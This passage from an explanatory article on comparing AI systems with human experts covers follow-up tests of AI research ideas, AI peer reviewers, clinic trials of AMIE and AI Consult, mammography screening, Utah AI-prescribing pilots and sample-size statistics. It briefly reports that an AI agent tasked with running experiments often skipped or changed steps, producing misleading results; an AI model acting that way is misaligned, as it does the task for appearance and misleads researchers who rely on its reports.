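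One of the human ideas was to make a language model act as if it had forgotten dangerous knowledge. One copy of the model detects questions on forbidden topics, another deflects them, a third answers everything else, and a fourth checks the answers. When a participant built this system, the model's score on a multiple-choice test of dangerous biology fell from 70.9% to 26.3%, close to guessing, while its score on general knowledge fell by only three points. The judges gave the project 5.3 overall, well above average.

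The table shows the average scores for the same 43 ideas before and after anyone carried them out.

| | Researchers' ideas, before → after | Change | AI ideas, before → after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 → 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 → 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 → 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 → 3.41 | −1.98 |

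Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the researchers' ideas on all four measures, and the AI ideas went from ahead to behind on each. The final differences are not statistically significant when each project counts once. Some are significant when each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but several reviews of one project are not independent evidence about AI ideas in general. The follow-up therefore shows that the AI's lead disappeared, but not whether its ideas were worse. Neither group scored well in absolute terms. On the overall scale, 4 meant "Ok but not good enough" for a major conference and 3 meant a clear rejection.

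The judges' comments suggest why the AI ideas' scores fell. Before the experiments, many judges assumed that a method would work and rated how exciting that would be. Afterwards, judges could see whether it had worked. One judge gave an AI idea called "Empathetic Cascading Networks" a low score because it barely improved on a simple instruction to be empathetic. Judges could also see weak comparisons, high running costs and unsuitable measures of success in the papers, which had been easy to overlook in the proposals.

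The fall in novelty is odder, since a method that fails is just as original as one that works. Reviewers may have found it easier to see that a method resembled earlier work once they could read a write-up of the experiment. Projects that lost points overall also tended to lose them for novelty (the correlation was 0.81), so disappointment with the results may have lowered the other scores too.

### Other explanations for the drop

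The participants changed some of the plans, and replacing human raters with automated judges hurt the AI ideas more. An AI idea called "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting" proposed having native speakers and cultural experts rate a model's answers, which had excited a judge in 2024. The participant who took it on used an automated judge instead to save time and money, and a later judge criticised the lack of human ratings. The same thing happened to five other AI ideas and to none of the human ones. Without those six, the AI ideas still lost 2.01 points overall, so the substitutions explain little of the drop. They arguably count against the ideas anyway, since the instructions had asked for projects that someone could finish in three months.

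Other changes were about equally common in both groups (3.1 per AI idea and 2.9 per human idea), and Si and colleagues allowed none that altered the core method. The judges rated the AI and human projects almost equally faithful to the original plans (6.42 and 6.48 out of 10) and gave their code the same average score. This makes careless work on the AI ideas an unlikely explanation, although participants spent fewer hours on them (an average of 94, compared with 113 for the human ideas). The participants may have tried less hard on the AI ideas, or those ideas may have needed less work.

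The human ideas kept almost the same scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness. The new panel may have been stricter, and judges may expect more of a paper than of a proposal, but these differences applied to both groups of ideas. Stricter judging alone would have lowered the human ideas' scores too.

Luck is a better explanation for the fall in scores. Because the judges in 2024 agreed so little, an idea with a high score had probably drawn generous judges, and a second panel would tend to rate it lower even if nothing else had changed, an effect called *regression to the mean*. The AI ideas that participants carried out had started with an overall average of 5.38, while the AI's own selection had averaged 4.83 in the full study and Si's selection 5.32. If 4.83 is the fairer starting point for the AI ideas, and 4.69 for the human ideas, the falls become 1.4 and 0.7 points. The AI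 ideas still fall twice as far, but with 43 projects a gap of 0.7 points could be due to chance. For effectiveness, the adjusted falls are 1.4 and 0.3, so the drop there is harder to attribute to luck.

Dropouts may also have affected the result. Of the 66 people enrolled, 43 finished. One stopped because the idea was too vague to carry out. The others gave personal reasons, which people may be more likely to do when a project is going badly. The true drop was larger than the measured one if people abandoned the worst AI ideas, and smaller if they abandoned the worst human ideas.

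These doubts concern the size of the drop. The result most relevant to blinded comparisons is that a plan can look better than it proves to be, and the 2024 study could not detect this. Its large expert panel, matched topics and apparently successful blinding helped make the comparison of opinions fair, but the experts were judging how the experiments would turn out before anyone had run them.

The early scores were also poor predictors for individual ideas. Within each group, the correlation between an idea's early and later scores ranged from −0.32 to 0.21, depending on the measure. With so few ideas, all of these correlations are compatible with no relationship, though noise could be hiding a modest one. MLRC-Bench, a set of seven machine learning competitions in which AI agents propose a method and then run it, gave a similar result. Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.06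 between how innovative the methods seemed and how well they performed. They add that this doesn't make the novelty ratings wrong, since an original method can be useless.

Checking ideas this way is expensive. Based on the rates that Si and colleagues report, the 2024 study cost about $27,000 in payments to participants. The follow-up cost about $120,000, before computing costs, for fewer than half as many ideas. The team had tried to automate the work in 2024, but the AI agent often skipped or changed steps, so its results were misleading. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a later system that turns ideas for training language models into code, runs the experiments and feeds the results back to the model that proposes ideas. If such systems follow the original plans faithfully, researchers could test far more than 43 ideas.

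### Human and AI reviews of papers in Nature journals

Before publishing a paper, a journal asks other scientists to review it for problems. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared such reviews with AI-written ones for 82 papers in physics, biology, medicine and related fields. The papers came from *Nature* and its sister journals, including 73 from *Nature Communications*.

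The human baseline was the journals' own reviewers, up to three per paper. The AI reviewers were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which could read the manuscript, figures and code and search the web. They worked from the version posted before review. The team blocked the publishers' websites, but the models' training data may have included some of the published papers or reviews.

The team split the reviews into 2,960 individual criticisms. Forty-five scientists judged papers in their own specialties, spending a total of 469 hours on the task. They first decided whether a criticism was correct. If it was, they rated it significant, marginally significant or not significant. If it was at least marginally significant, they then decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. The judges also picked the best and worst human review of each paper.

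The study was effectively unblinded. The survey form referred to "AI Reviewer 1", "2" and "3", though it didn't name the models. Each AI criticism came with a labelled claim and a list of quotations, while human criticisms were ordinary paragraphs. The study can't measure how much this biased the judges, or in which direction.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance, from 0 to 2 | Enough evidence | Correct, significant and well supported |
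|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

All three AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more often significant. GPT-5.2 had a significantly higher share of criticisms that passed all three tests than the best human, and the other two models were about level with the best human. The best human was a demanding baseline because the judges chose that reviewer from up to three after reading all of their reviews.

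The last column overstates the AI reviewers' performance, however, because their instructions described much of the marking scheme. The prompt limited them to five criticisms, required each to be significant and supported by detailed evidence, and mentioned that experts would check their claims. The human reviewers had written for a journal editor and had never seen these criteria. A conscientious reviewer also reports typos and unclear labels, which helps the authors but lowers the share of significant criticisms. The AI audiologist had a similar advantage because it had practised on its judges' rubric.

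Counting criticisms gives a different result from comparing percentages. The judges gave full marks 544 times to criticisms from the best human reviewers and 259 times to criticisms from GPT-5.2, so authors would have received about twice as many useful points from the best human. When the judges compared whole reviews, they rated GPT-5.2 as good as or better than the best human 48.6% of the time. That figure includes ties, so an equally good reviewer would score above 50%, as in GDPval, and GPT-5.2 was level with the best human or slightly behind.

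The AI reviewers also tended to repeat each other. When the team paired criticisms of the same paper by two different AI models, about 21% of the pairs made the same point, compared with about 3% for two human reviewers. An editor who receives the same objection from three AI reviewers therefore has fewer than three independent opinions. But 26% of the AI criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews, and the judges considered 82% of those correct. Several came from reading the authors' code, which one judge said they rarely have time to do.

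All of the papers eventually appeared in these journals, so the study can't show how well an AI reviewer would recognise a paper that a journal should reject.

### Whether a criticism is right and whether it matters

Two of the AI criticisms show why these are different questions. Claude Opus 4.5 objected that a paper on air pollution had not corrected for a known bias in climate models. The judge replied that the paper makes this correction at lines 489 to 496, which anyone can check in the manuscript. GPT-5.2 complained that a particle physics paper gave too little detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis. The judge agreed that the details were missing but called the criticism irrelevant, because physicists at CERN keep that information within their collaboration and nobody expects them to publish it. A scientist who thinks this custom should change might have called the same criticism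 important. Ignorance of a field's customs was the most common complaint about the AI reviewers, accounting for 54 of 260 negative comments.

To measure agreement, a second scientist independently judged 27 of the papers. The two judges agreed on whether a human reviewer's criticism was correct 84.7% of the time, and on its significance 60.2% of the time.

The two percentages aren't directly comparable, though. Judges had two options for correctness and three for significance, which gave them more ways to differ on significance. They also called nearly every criticism correct, and kappa is low when one verdict dominates. For human criticisms, kappa was only 0.12 for correctness but 0.34 for significance, which reverses the order of the percentages. The percentages and kappas together imply that chance alone would have produced about 83% agreement on correctness and 40% on significance, so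 the judges beat chance by 2 points on correctness and 20 on significance.

Kim and colleagues prefer a different statistic, Gwet's AC1, which assumes that chance agreement is small when one verdict dominates. It gives 0.81 for correctness and 0.43 for significance, restoring the original order. The choice of formula thus decides which question looks more reliable. The underlying counts, which follow from the paper's figures, are easier to interpret:

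| Verdicts on correctness | Human criticisms | AI criticisms |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges said correct | 470 | 273 |
| The judges differed | 87 | 42 |
| Both judges said incorrect | 11 | 25 |
| Raw agreement | 84.7% | 87.6% |
| Kappa | 0.12 | 0.47 |

When one judge rejected a human reviewer's criticism, the other also rejected it only about one time in five. When one judge rejected an AI reviewer's criticism, the other also rejected it slightly more than half the time. So the experts agreed that most criticisms were right but rarely agreed on which human criticisms were wrong. The AI reviewers' mistakes may have been easier to confirm because many were simple misreadings, such as missing the correction in the air pollution paper.

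Both judges rejected 7.4% of the AI criticisms and 1.9% of the human ones, which strengthens the finding that the AI reviewers were less accurate. This gap is much wider than the one in any single judge's verdicts. Some of the gap may come from the greater length of the AI's criticisms, since judges were told to reject any criticism that contained even one incorrect part.

The AI reviewers' lead on significance is less certain. The judges knew which criticisms came from an AI, and judgments of significance depend on taste and custom, which leaves more room for bias. Random disagreement between judges can't explain the lead, because it would tend to shrink a real one. The team could have blinded the judges by rewriting all the criticisms as short paragraphs in the same format, though this would have removed some of the AI's supporting quotations.

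Conference decisions offer another way to check reviews. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compared human and AI reviews of 1,850 submissions to ICLR 2026, a large AI conference. Each paper had at least two reviews of each kind. The average human score separated accepted from rejected papers somewhat better than the average AI score (0.80 compared with 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). This check is partly circular because the people who made the decisions could draw on the reviews, so the result may reflect which reviews they trusted as well as which were right.

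For research ideas, the decisive check was to run the experiments. The equivalent for a review would be to have authors act on it and see, for instance, whether a requested reanalysis changes the paper's conclusion. Surveying authors is an easier substitute. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey from another AI conference, AAAI-26, which gave every main-track submission an AI review as well as human ones. Respondents preferred the AI reviews on six of nine measures of quality. But when asked whether the AI review had raised important points that the human reviewers missed, 34.4% of authors agreed and 37.6% disagreed.

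## Expert panels in working clinics

Most of the medical studies described so far gave an AI system a set of notes, or a patient played by an actor or another program, and asked experts to judge what it wrote. Those studies test the system, but testing its use means trying it in ordinary clinical work, where patients leave things out, staff may ignore good advice, and a doctor can examine the patient before deciding. Such tests begin at step five of the nine-step path that MYCIN's developers drew up, and MYCIN never reached that step.

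Researchers still use blinded expert panels in working clinics. The ratings are harder to interpret there because the AI and the people in the comparison can influence each other's work.

### AMIE before an urgent care appointment

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tried AMIE with real patients at a large primary care practice in Boston. AMIE is the Google system that had outscored doctors in typed consultations with actors. The practice belongs to Beth Israel Deaconess, the hospital in the emergency room study, and Brodeur and Rodman worked on both studies.

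One hundred patients exchanged typed messages with AMIE up to five days before their urgent care appointments. AMIE asked about their symptoms and then suggested possible diagnoses to discuss at the appointment. The clinic sent the transcript and a summary to whoever was due to see the patient, usually a doctor and sometimes a nurse practitioner. AMIE also wrote a plan for tests, treatment and follow-up, which the study team withheld from patients and doctors.

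A physician watched every chat live through a shared screen and could stop it if someone was in danger, the chat was causing serious distress, AMIE might do clinical harm, or the patient asked. No physician had to stop a chat. The supervisors spoke to patients about three of the chats: once to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once because AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming. They also talked to every patient afterwards and corrected any errors they had noticed. The safety result therefore applies to AMIE with a doctor watching, and 100 chats without a stop are still compatible with a true stop rate of two or three in a hundred.

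The patients were also easier than the clinic's usual mix. They had to be adults already registered there, with English as their main language, one main complaint and a laptop or desktop computer. Clinic staff had already decided that these patients did not need emergency care. The study excluded pregnancy and mental health complaints. The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits during the study, and 140 eligible patients agreed to take part. Of these, 114 started a chat, 100 finished one and 98 attended their appointment. More than half of the clinic's urgent care visits were by people over 60, but about half of the participants were under 50.

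### The final diagnosis, eight weeks later

Three internists reviewed each patient's chart eight weeks after the appointment and settled on a final diagnosis without seeing AMIE's output. Two of them then scored AMIE's lists of suggested diagnoses against the final one. AMIE had included the final diagnosis, or something very close, for 88 of the 98 patients (90%). It was among the first three suggestions for 73 patients and came first for 55.

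The three internists did not see AMIE's output, but it could still have influenced their answer. They worked from the chart, and the clinic had sent AMIE's suggestions to the person who wrote up the appointment. In 52 cases no test confirmed the diagnosis, so the reference standard was largely a clinician's opinion. If AMIE's list had shaped that opinion, AMIE would have been credited for matching its own suggestions. The Leeds team avoided this problem in 1971 by withholding the program's diagnosis from the surgeons.

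AMIE was somewhat more accurate in those 52 cases than in the 46 with a confirming test, as one would expect if its suggestions had influenced the charts. But the difference was not significant, and problems that need no tests are probably easier to diagnose. AMIE's accuracy was still high in the 46 confirmed cases, which are the better evidence.

### Two plans in one format

The team also compared the quality of AMIE's diagnoses and management plans with that of the doctors'. The internists copied the doctors' versions from the charts. AMIE usually listed more diagnoses, so for each patient the team cut the longer list to the length of the shorter one. A Google language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then rewrote both management plans under the same three headings: diagnostic steps, treatment and follow-up. The team checked 270 outputs by hand to make sure the rewriting had not changed the meaning.

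Eight internists judged the plans, three for each patient, and the team used the median of their ratings. They rated each plan separately on a five-point scale and also compared the two side by side. The judges' initials all match those of the paper's co-authors. Some had also supervised chats, but none judged a patient whose chat they had supervised.

The blinding was only partly effective. Brodeur and colleagues report that the judges guessed the source in 84% of cases and guessed correctly in 59%. The second figure is a share of all 98 patients, including those for whom the judges made no guess. Of the guesses they made, about 70% were right (59 / 84), compared with the 50% expected by chance. The common format removed differences in layout and length, but a plan's content can still reveal its author. For instance, a doctor who has felt a patient's abdomen may order fewer tests than a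 program that has only read the patient's messages.

The judges found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses (p = 0.6), or in the appropriateness (p = 0.1) or safety (p = 1.0) of the plans. They rated the doctors' plans significantly higher for practicality (p = 0.003) and cost-effectiveness (p = 0.004).

### Why the result does not show that AMIE equals a doctor

AMIE's lead over doctors in the earlier study with actors did not carry over to the clinic. One likely reason is that the doctors saw patients in person or by video instead of having to type, which answers the main objection to the earlier study.

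The doctors also had much more information than AMIE. They could examine the patient and read the medical record. In 44 of the 60 appointments for which doctors returned surveys, they had also seen AMIE's transcript or summary. In 57% of those 44, they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did. The study therefore compared AMIE working alone with doctors who often had AMIE's help. A second group of patients whose doctors received no transcript would have shown how the doctors did without it.

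Some features of the study may have favoured AMIE. A doctor writes a chart entry in a hurry, for colleagues who can ask questions, and may leave out advice given aloud. AMIE wrote its plan as a complete document. Shortening AMIE's lists of possible diagnoses may also have hidden a fault, since a doctor who receives too many may order needless tests.

With only 98 patients, the lack of a significant difference is also weak evidence of equality. The team used a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of questions, here five, to guard against chance findings. If the published figures include that correction, as the value of 1.0 suggests, the uncorrected p-value for appropriateness was about 0.02, and a study that asked only about appropriateness would have reported a significant difference. To show that two producers are equally good, researchers have to decide in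 advance how large a difference would matter and then collect enough cases to rule it out.

Judges and real patients in the clinic study rated some of the same qualities, which allows a check on the panel itself. On all four shared items, including empathy and understanding the patient's concerns, the judges rated AMIE higher than the patients did. Fewer than half of the patients felt that AMIE would keep their information confidential or that it was honest and trustworthy. Patients also gave lower ratings than the actors had. Doctors reading transcripts may judge well whether AMIE's questions were medically sensible, but they can't stand in for patients in judging how the conversation felt.

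### AI Consult in Nairobi

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) tested AI Consult in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. Unlike AMIE, which spoke to patients directly, AI Consult checks the work of the person treating them. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, built it on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It reads the electronic record as the clinician fills it in. A green tick means it found no problems, and a yellow bell signals advice. A red warning blocks the screen until the clinician acknowledges it, but the clinician always makes the decision.

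Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year of supervised practice. In each of 15 clinics, Penda randomly gave about half of the clinical officers access to the tool. The 57 with access handled 20,589 of the study's visits, and the 49 without it handled 18,990.

OpenAI recruited 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, to rate the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits. The physicians did not know that the study involved an AI tool or which records came from clinicians who had it. They rated four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. Korom and colleagues report that the tool reduced treatment errors by 12.7%, preventing one error in every 13.9 visits, or 7.2 per 100. The treatment error rate without the tool was therefore about 57% (7.2 / 0.127).

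| Part of the visit | Errors without AI Consult | Errors with AI Consult | Relative reduction | Kappa between physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% | 0.26 |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% | 0.29 |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% | 0.23 |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 13% | 0.22 |

All four reductions were statistically significant, though only narrowly for testing errors. The high error rates are hard to interpret on their own because most of the panel physicians worked outside Kenya and may have expected more than a busy Nairobi clinic can provide. Any such strictness applied to both groups, so it doesn't undermine the comparison.

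The physicians often disagreed. Their kappa for treatment errors was 0.22. Because about half of the visits had errors, this means that two physicians agreed on whether there was an error about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement among MYCIN's meningitis judges was about as low. The Nairobi study could still detect a modest effect because it had thousands of visits.

### Better records or better care

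The physicians judged what clinicians had written down, and AI Consult encouraged clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Penda had instructed the tool to give a red warning whenever vital signs were missing. A clinician who had taken a child's temperature but not typed it in would see the warning and add the number. The record would then be better although the care was the same, and blinding the physicians does not correct for that.

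This probably explains part of the improvement in history-taking, which was the largest of the four improvements. It is a less convincing explanation for the fall in wrong prescriptions that the physicians also reported, because a longer note does not make a wrong prescription correct.

Ratings by language models of the same kind of records showed larger effects than the physicians' ratings did. Treatment errors fell by 21.5% in GPT-4.1's ratings, compared with 12.7% in the physicians'. The physicians' figure is safer to rely on, because a language model also produced the warnings. Korom and colleagues suggest that clinicians may therefore have learned to write notes that a language model rates highly, which may explain the difference.

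Patients' reports showed no clear benefit. Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit and reached about 38% of them. Among those reached, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). The study was too small to detect an effect of that size, and most people with minor illnesses recover whatever the clinic does.

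Patients' behaviour can even make worse care look better. Patients were less likely to seek care elsewhere when a physician judged that they had received an inappropriate medicine (7.9%, compared with 12.3%). Some had presumably wanted an antibiotic and were satisfied with one they did not need. A blinded physician can recognise this as an error that a satisfaction survey would miss.

OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis, and several of the researchers worked for OpenAI or Penda. Korom and colleagues call for larger studies designed to measure patients' health.

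### Good warnings that nobody acted on

Penda's experience also shows that a system can give good advice without having much effect. The clinics had introduced an earlier version in 2024, which gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button. Penda's quality team checked 100 of its responses, rated 85 of them 4 or 5 out of 5 and found none unsafe. A panel that read only the responses would have approved of that version, but clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

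The new version ran automatically. Penda also ran it silently for the clinicians without access, recording the warnings they would have seen. In the first weeks, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red warning unresolved. Staff who sat with clinicians found that its responses arrived too late to be useful, a problem that testing before the launch had not revealed. Penda made the tool faster, appointed colleagues to promote it, coached clinicians and showed them how they ranked on unresolved warnings. The share fell to 20% in the group with AI and stayed at 40% in the group without it.

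Treatment errors followed a similar pattern. The reduction was only 4.3% in the first month, which could have been chance, and 12.7% afterwards. The later figure reflects the tool together with the coaching and the rankings, which the other group did not receive. Another hospital that only installed the software might get the smaller effect. Visits also took longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

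One patient in each group died after a visit in which AI Consult had raised red warnings. The system did well in both cases, judged on its output alone. The first patient was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, whose clinician was in the group without access and could not see the warnings. The second was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, whose clinician had the tool. The warnings recommended oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. But red warnings did not always appear this early in the study, and Penda could not establish whether the clinician had seen them.

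### Members of the public with a chatbot

The gap can be wider when the user has no medical training. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people written medical scenarios and asked what the condition might be and what to do about it, such as staying at home or calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each person to a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source.

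The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models.

| | Models alone, on average | People using the models | Compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | less than 34.5% | no better |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | less than 44.2% | no better |

The models had the knowledge, but most of it didn't reach users through conversation. A researcher who pastes in a whole scenario gives the model every relevant detail, while a user may mention a headache but not how suddenly it started. The user may then miss the one suggestion that matters in the chatbot's reply.

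Conversations between chatbots and simulated patients did not predict how badly real users would do. This is a reason for caution about other studies that use a language model as the patient, including those of MIRA and the AI audiologist. The participants were only imagining an illness, though, and newer chatbots may be better at asking for missing details. Only another test with users can show whether they are.

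### Counting cancers

In breast cancer screening, researchers can test an AI without asking experts to rate its work. If screening misses a cancer, the woman or her doctor may discover it before her next screening. Counting these *interval cancers* shows how many cancers the screening missed.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, tested AI-supported screening in a randomised trial in Sweden. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, 53,043 women had screening with AI support and 52,872 had standard screening, in which two radiologists read every scan. The AI gave each scan a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and it marked suspicious areas. The trial therefore tested radiologists using the AI in this routine,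 not whether the AI can read a scan as well as a radiologist.

HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading* (2026) gives the rate of interval cancers as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. That is about 82 women and 93 women, a difference that could be due to chance. But this was a *non-inferiority* trial, which sets a limit in advance on how much worse the new method may be, and the results ruled out anything beyond that limit. AMIE's clinic study found no significant difference but lacked this kind of evidence.

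Screening with AI support also found a larger share of the cancers, 80.5% compared with 73.8% without it, epocrates reports. This increase did not come from more false alarms, since 98.5% of women without cancer correctly received a clear result in both groups.

These figures, together with the number of interval cancers, imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI support and 262 without. The AI group therefore had roughly 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers may be ones that the next screening would have caught, in which case the women gained from earlier treatment. Others may have grown so slowly that they would never have caused trouble. Telling these apart requires following the women for longer. Encouragingly, the AI group had fewer interval cancers of the invasive, larger and more aggressive kinds.

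A trial like this is slow. The first women joined in April 2021 and the results appeared in January 2026, and most AI systems would be replaced several times in that period. Few professions also have such a clear outcome to count.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah is trying a quicker route, in which real patients use a system while doctors gradually check less of its work. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reported in October that the state had allowed an AI from Nolla Health to prescribe acne treatments. Patients answer questions and scan their faces with a phone. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the AI handles mild to moderate acne and can prescribe only topical treatments. Anything else goes to a human clinician.

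ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) sets out the company's three stages:

| Stage | Patients | What physicians check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians must each approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case after the AI has prescribed, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a clinician |

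Before the AI can move to the next stage, it must reach 95% agreement with physicians and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight.

This limits the damage a bad system could do, since doctors see all of its early work before any patient does. But 95% agreement is a less demanding measure of competence than it sounds. The physicians know an AI wrote the prescription, and they approve it without first writing their own, which MYCIN's judges had to do. When a common condition has only a short list of mild treatments, even a careless prescriber might agree with doctors much of the time.

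The figure also depends on how the company counts agreement, as an earlier pilot in Utah shows. Since January 2026, an AI from Doctronic has renewed prescriptions that humans had written. Physicians agreed with 91% of its renewals, and with 97% after a second physician had reviewed them, according to ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* If the 95% rule had applied, the AI would have failed on the first count and passed on the second. If the second physician reviewed only the cases where the first disagreed, the review could not have lowered the figure.

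Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the Doctronic pilot, and the state replied in Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). KSL reports that board members helped design the acne pilot. The state's 12-month contract with Nolla, Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), states that it is not an endorsement and forbids the company to disclaim liability for harm in its terms of service.

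Requiring no serious adverse events is a sensible precaution but reveals little about skill, because even the wrong cream for mild acne seldom causes serious harm. A poor prescriber would more often leave the acne no better. Nolla asks patients about their progress every week and sends the state monthly reports, so it may well collect the relevant information. But acne gets better or worse on its own, and the published plan includes no comparison group. To find out whether the AI's patients do as well as a dermatologist's, some applicants could be randomly assigned to a dermatologist, and someone who doesn't know which patients the AI treated could compare photographs of all the patients' skin taken three months later.

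## How many cases and judges a comparison needs

Even a well-blinded comparison can mislead by chance, because it may include cases that suit the AI system or judges who like its style. Adding cases reduces the first risk and adding judges reduces the second, but a large number of one can't make up for a small number of the other.

### Ten patients

A majority of the meningitis panel accepted MYCIN's treatment for 7 of 10 patients. With another ten patients of the same kind, the number could easily have been 5 or 9. A *95% confidence interval* shows this uncertainty as a range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. If researchers calculated such a range for every study, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true rate.

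The textbook formula for a share p of n cases is

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

which gives 42% to 98% for MYCIN. It works badly for small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that the interval shrinks to nothing when a system gets every question right, as if 20 correct answers out of 20 proved that it could never fail. In their simulations with 100 questions, the supposed 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which centres the range as though the study had about four extra cases, half of them successes:

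centre = (7 + 1.92) / (10 + 3.84) = 64.5%

half-width = 1.96 × √(10 × 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.96) / (10 + 3.84) = 24.8 points

MYCIN's true rate could therefore be anywhere from about 40% to 89%. The choice of formula matters much less in larger samples. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example with 300 texts, where the textbook interval is 84.3% to 91.7% and the Wilson interval is 83.8% to 91.2%.

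The next table shows how the Wilson interval narrows if the share stays at 70%. Halving its width takes about four times as many cases.

| Cases | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 10 | 40% to 89% |
| 40 | 55% to 82% |
| 100 | 60% to 78% |
| 400 | 65% to 74% |

These figures assume the cases were drawn at random. A physician picked MYCIN's ten cases for difficulty and variety, so its interval is only a rough guide, even to its performance on hard cases.

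The significance test that Yu and colleagues reported does not account for chance in the choice of patients. Its degrees of freedom are 9 and 70. Eight judges each gave a total score to ten producers, which makes 80 observations, and subtracting one for each producer leaves 70. If they had instead used one score per patient for each producer, there would have been 100 observations, leaving 90. The test therefore suggests only that another panel would also have found differences between the producers on the same ten patients.

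### Eighty verdicts on ten patients

MYCIN's other score, 52 acceptable verdicts out of 80, looks more precise because 80 is a larger number. But the 80 verdicts cover only ten patients, and judges who read the same prescription tend to reach the same view. A second verdict on one prescription therefore adds less information than a verdict on a new patient. The *effective sample size* allows for this:

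effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the total number of ratings, m is the number of ratings per case, and r is the correlation between two ratings of the same case. If r is 0.3, MYCIN's 80 verdicts are equivalent to 80 / (1 + 7 × 0.3), or about 26 independent ones, and the interval around its 65% score widens from 54–75% to 46–80%. If r is about 0.18, the kappa estimated earlier for this panel, the verdicts are equivalent to about 35 independent ones.

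Even a tiny correlation within groups matters when the groups are large. *What Is an Intracluster Correlation Coefficient?* (Killip, Mahfoud and Pearce, 2004) describes a trial in which four doctors each recruit 32 patients. Patients of the same doctor resemble each other slightly (r = 0.017), so the 128 patients provide only as much information as 84 independent ones. The trial's chance of detecting the effect it was designed for falls from 80% to 61%.

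Researchers who can afford 80 verdicts could spread them in several ways. With r at 0.3 again, the effective samples are:

| Cases | Judges per case | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 26 |
| 20 | 4 | 42 |
| 40 | 2 | 62 |
| 80 | 1 | 80 |

With ten cases, even an unlimited number of judges would give an effective sample of only 33. But using one judge per case is worse than the table suggests, because there would be no way to measure how much the judges disagree. And if the same person judged all 80 cases, the result would depend on that person's taste. The formula allows for several judges rating one case, but not for one judge rating many cases.

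In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) simulated comparisons between two AI models using real ratings of toxic online comments, which people had given in batches of 20. They needed 500 ratings to show that one model was more accurate when they treated the ratings of each comment as unrelated to the rest of the batch, but 2,500 when they kept each batch's raters together.

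The same correction applies to GDPval, whose judges made nine comparisons per task for each model, according to Patwardhan and colleagues. If r were 0.3, the 1,980 comparisons would be equivalent to about 580 independent ones, and the margin of error around Claude Opus 4.1's 47.6% would grow from about 2 points to 4. Tests marked against an answer key have a similar problem when several questions are about the same passage. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), accounting for related questions more than tripled the margin of error in some cases, which is equivalent to losing more than eight-ninths of the questions.

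### Why three radiologists are too few

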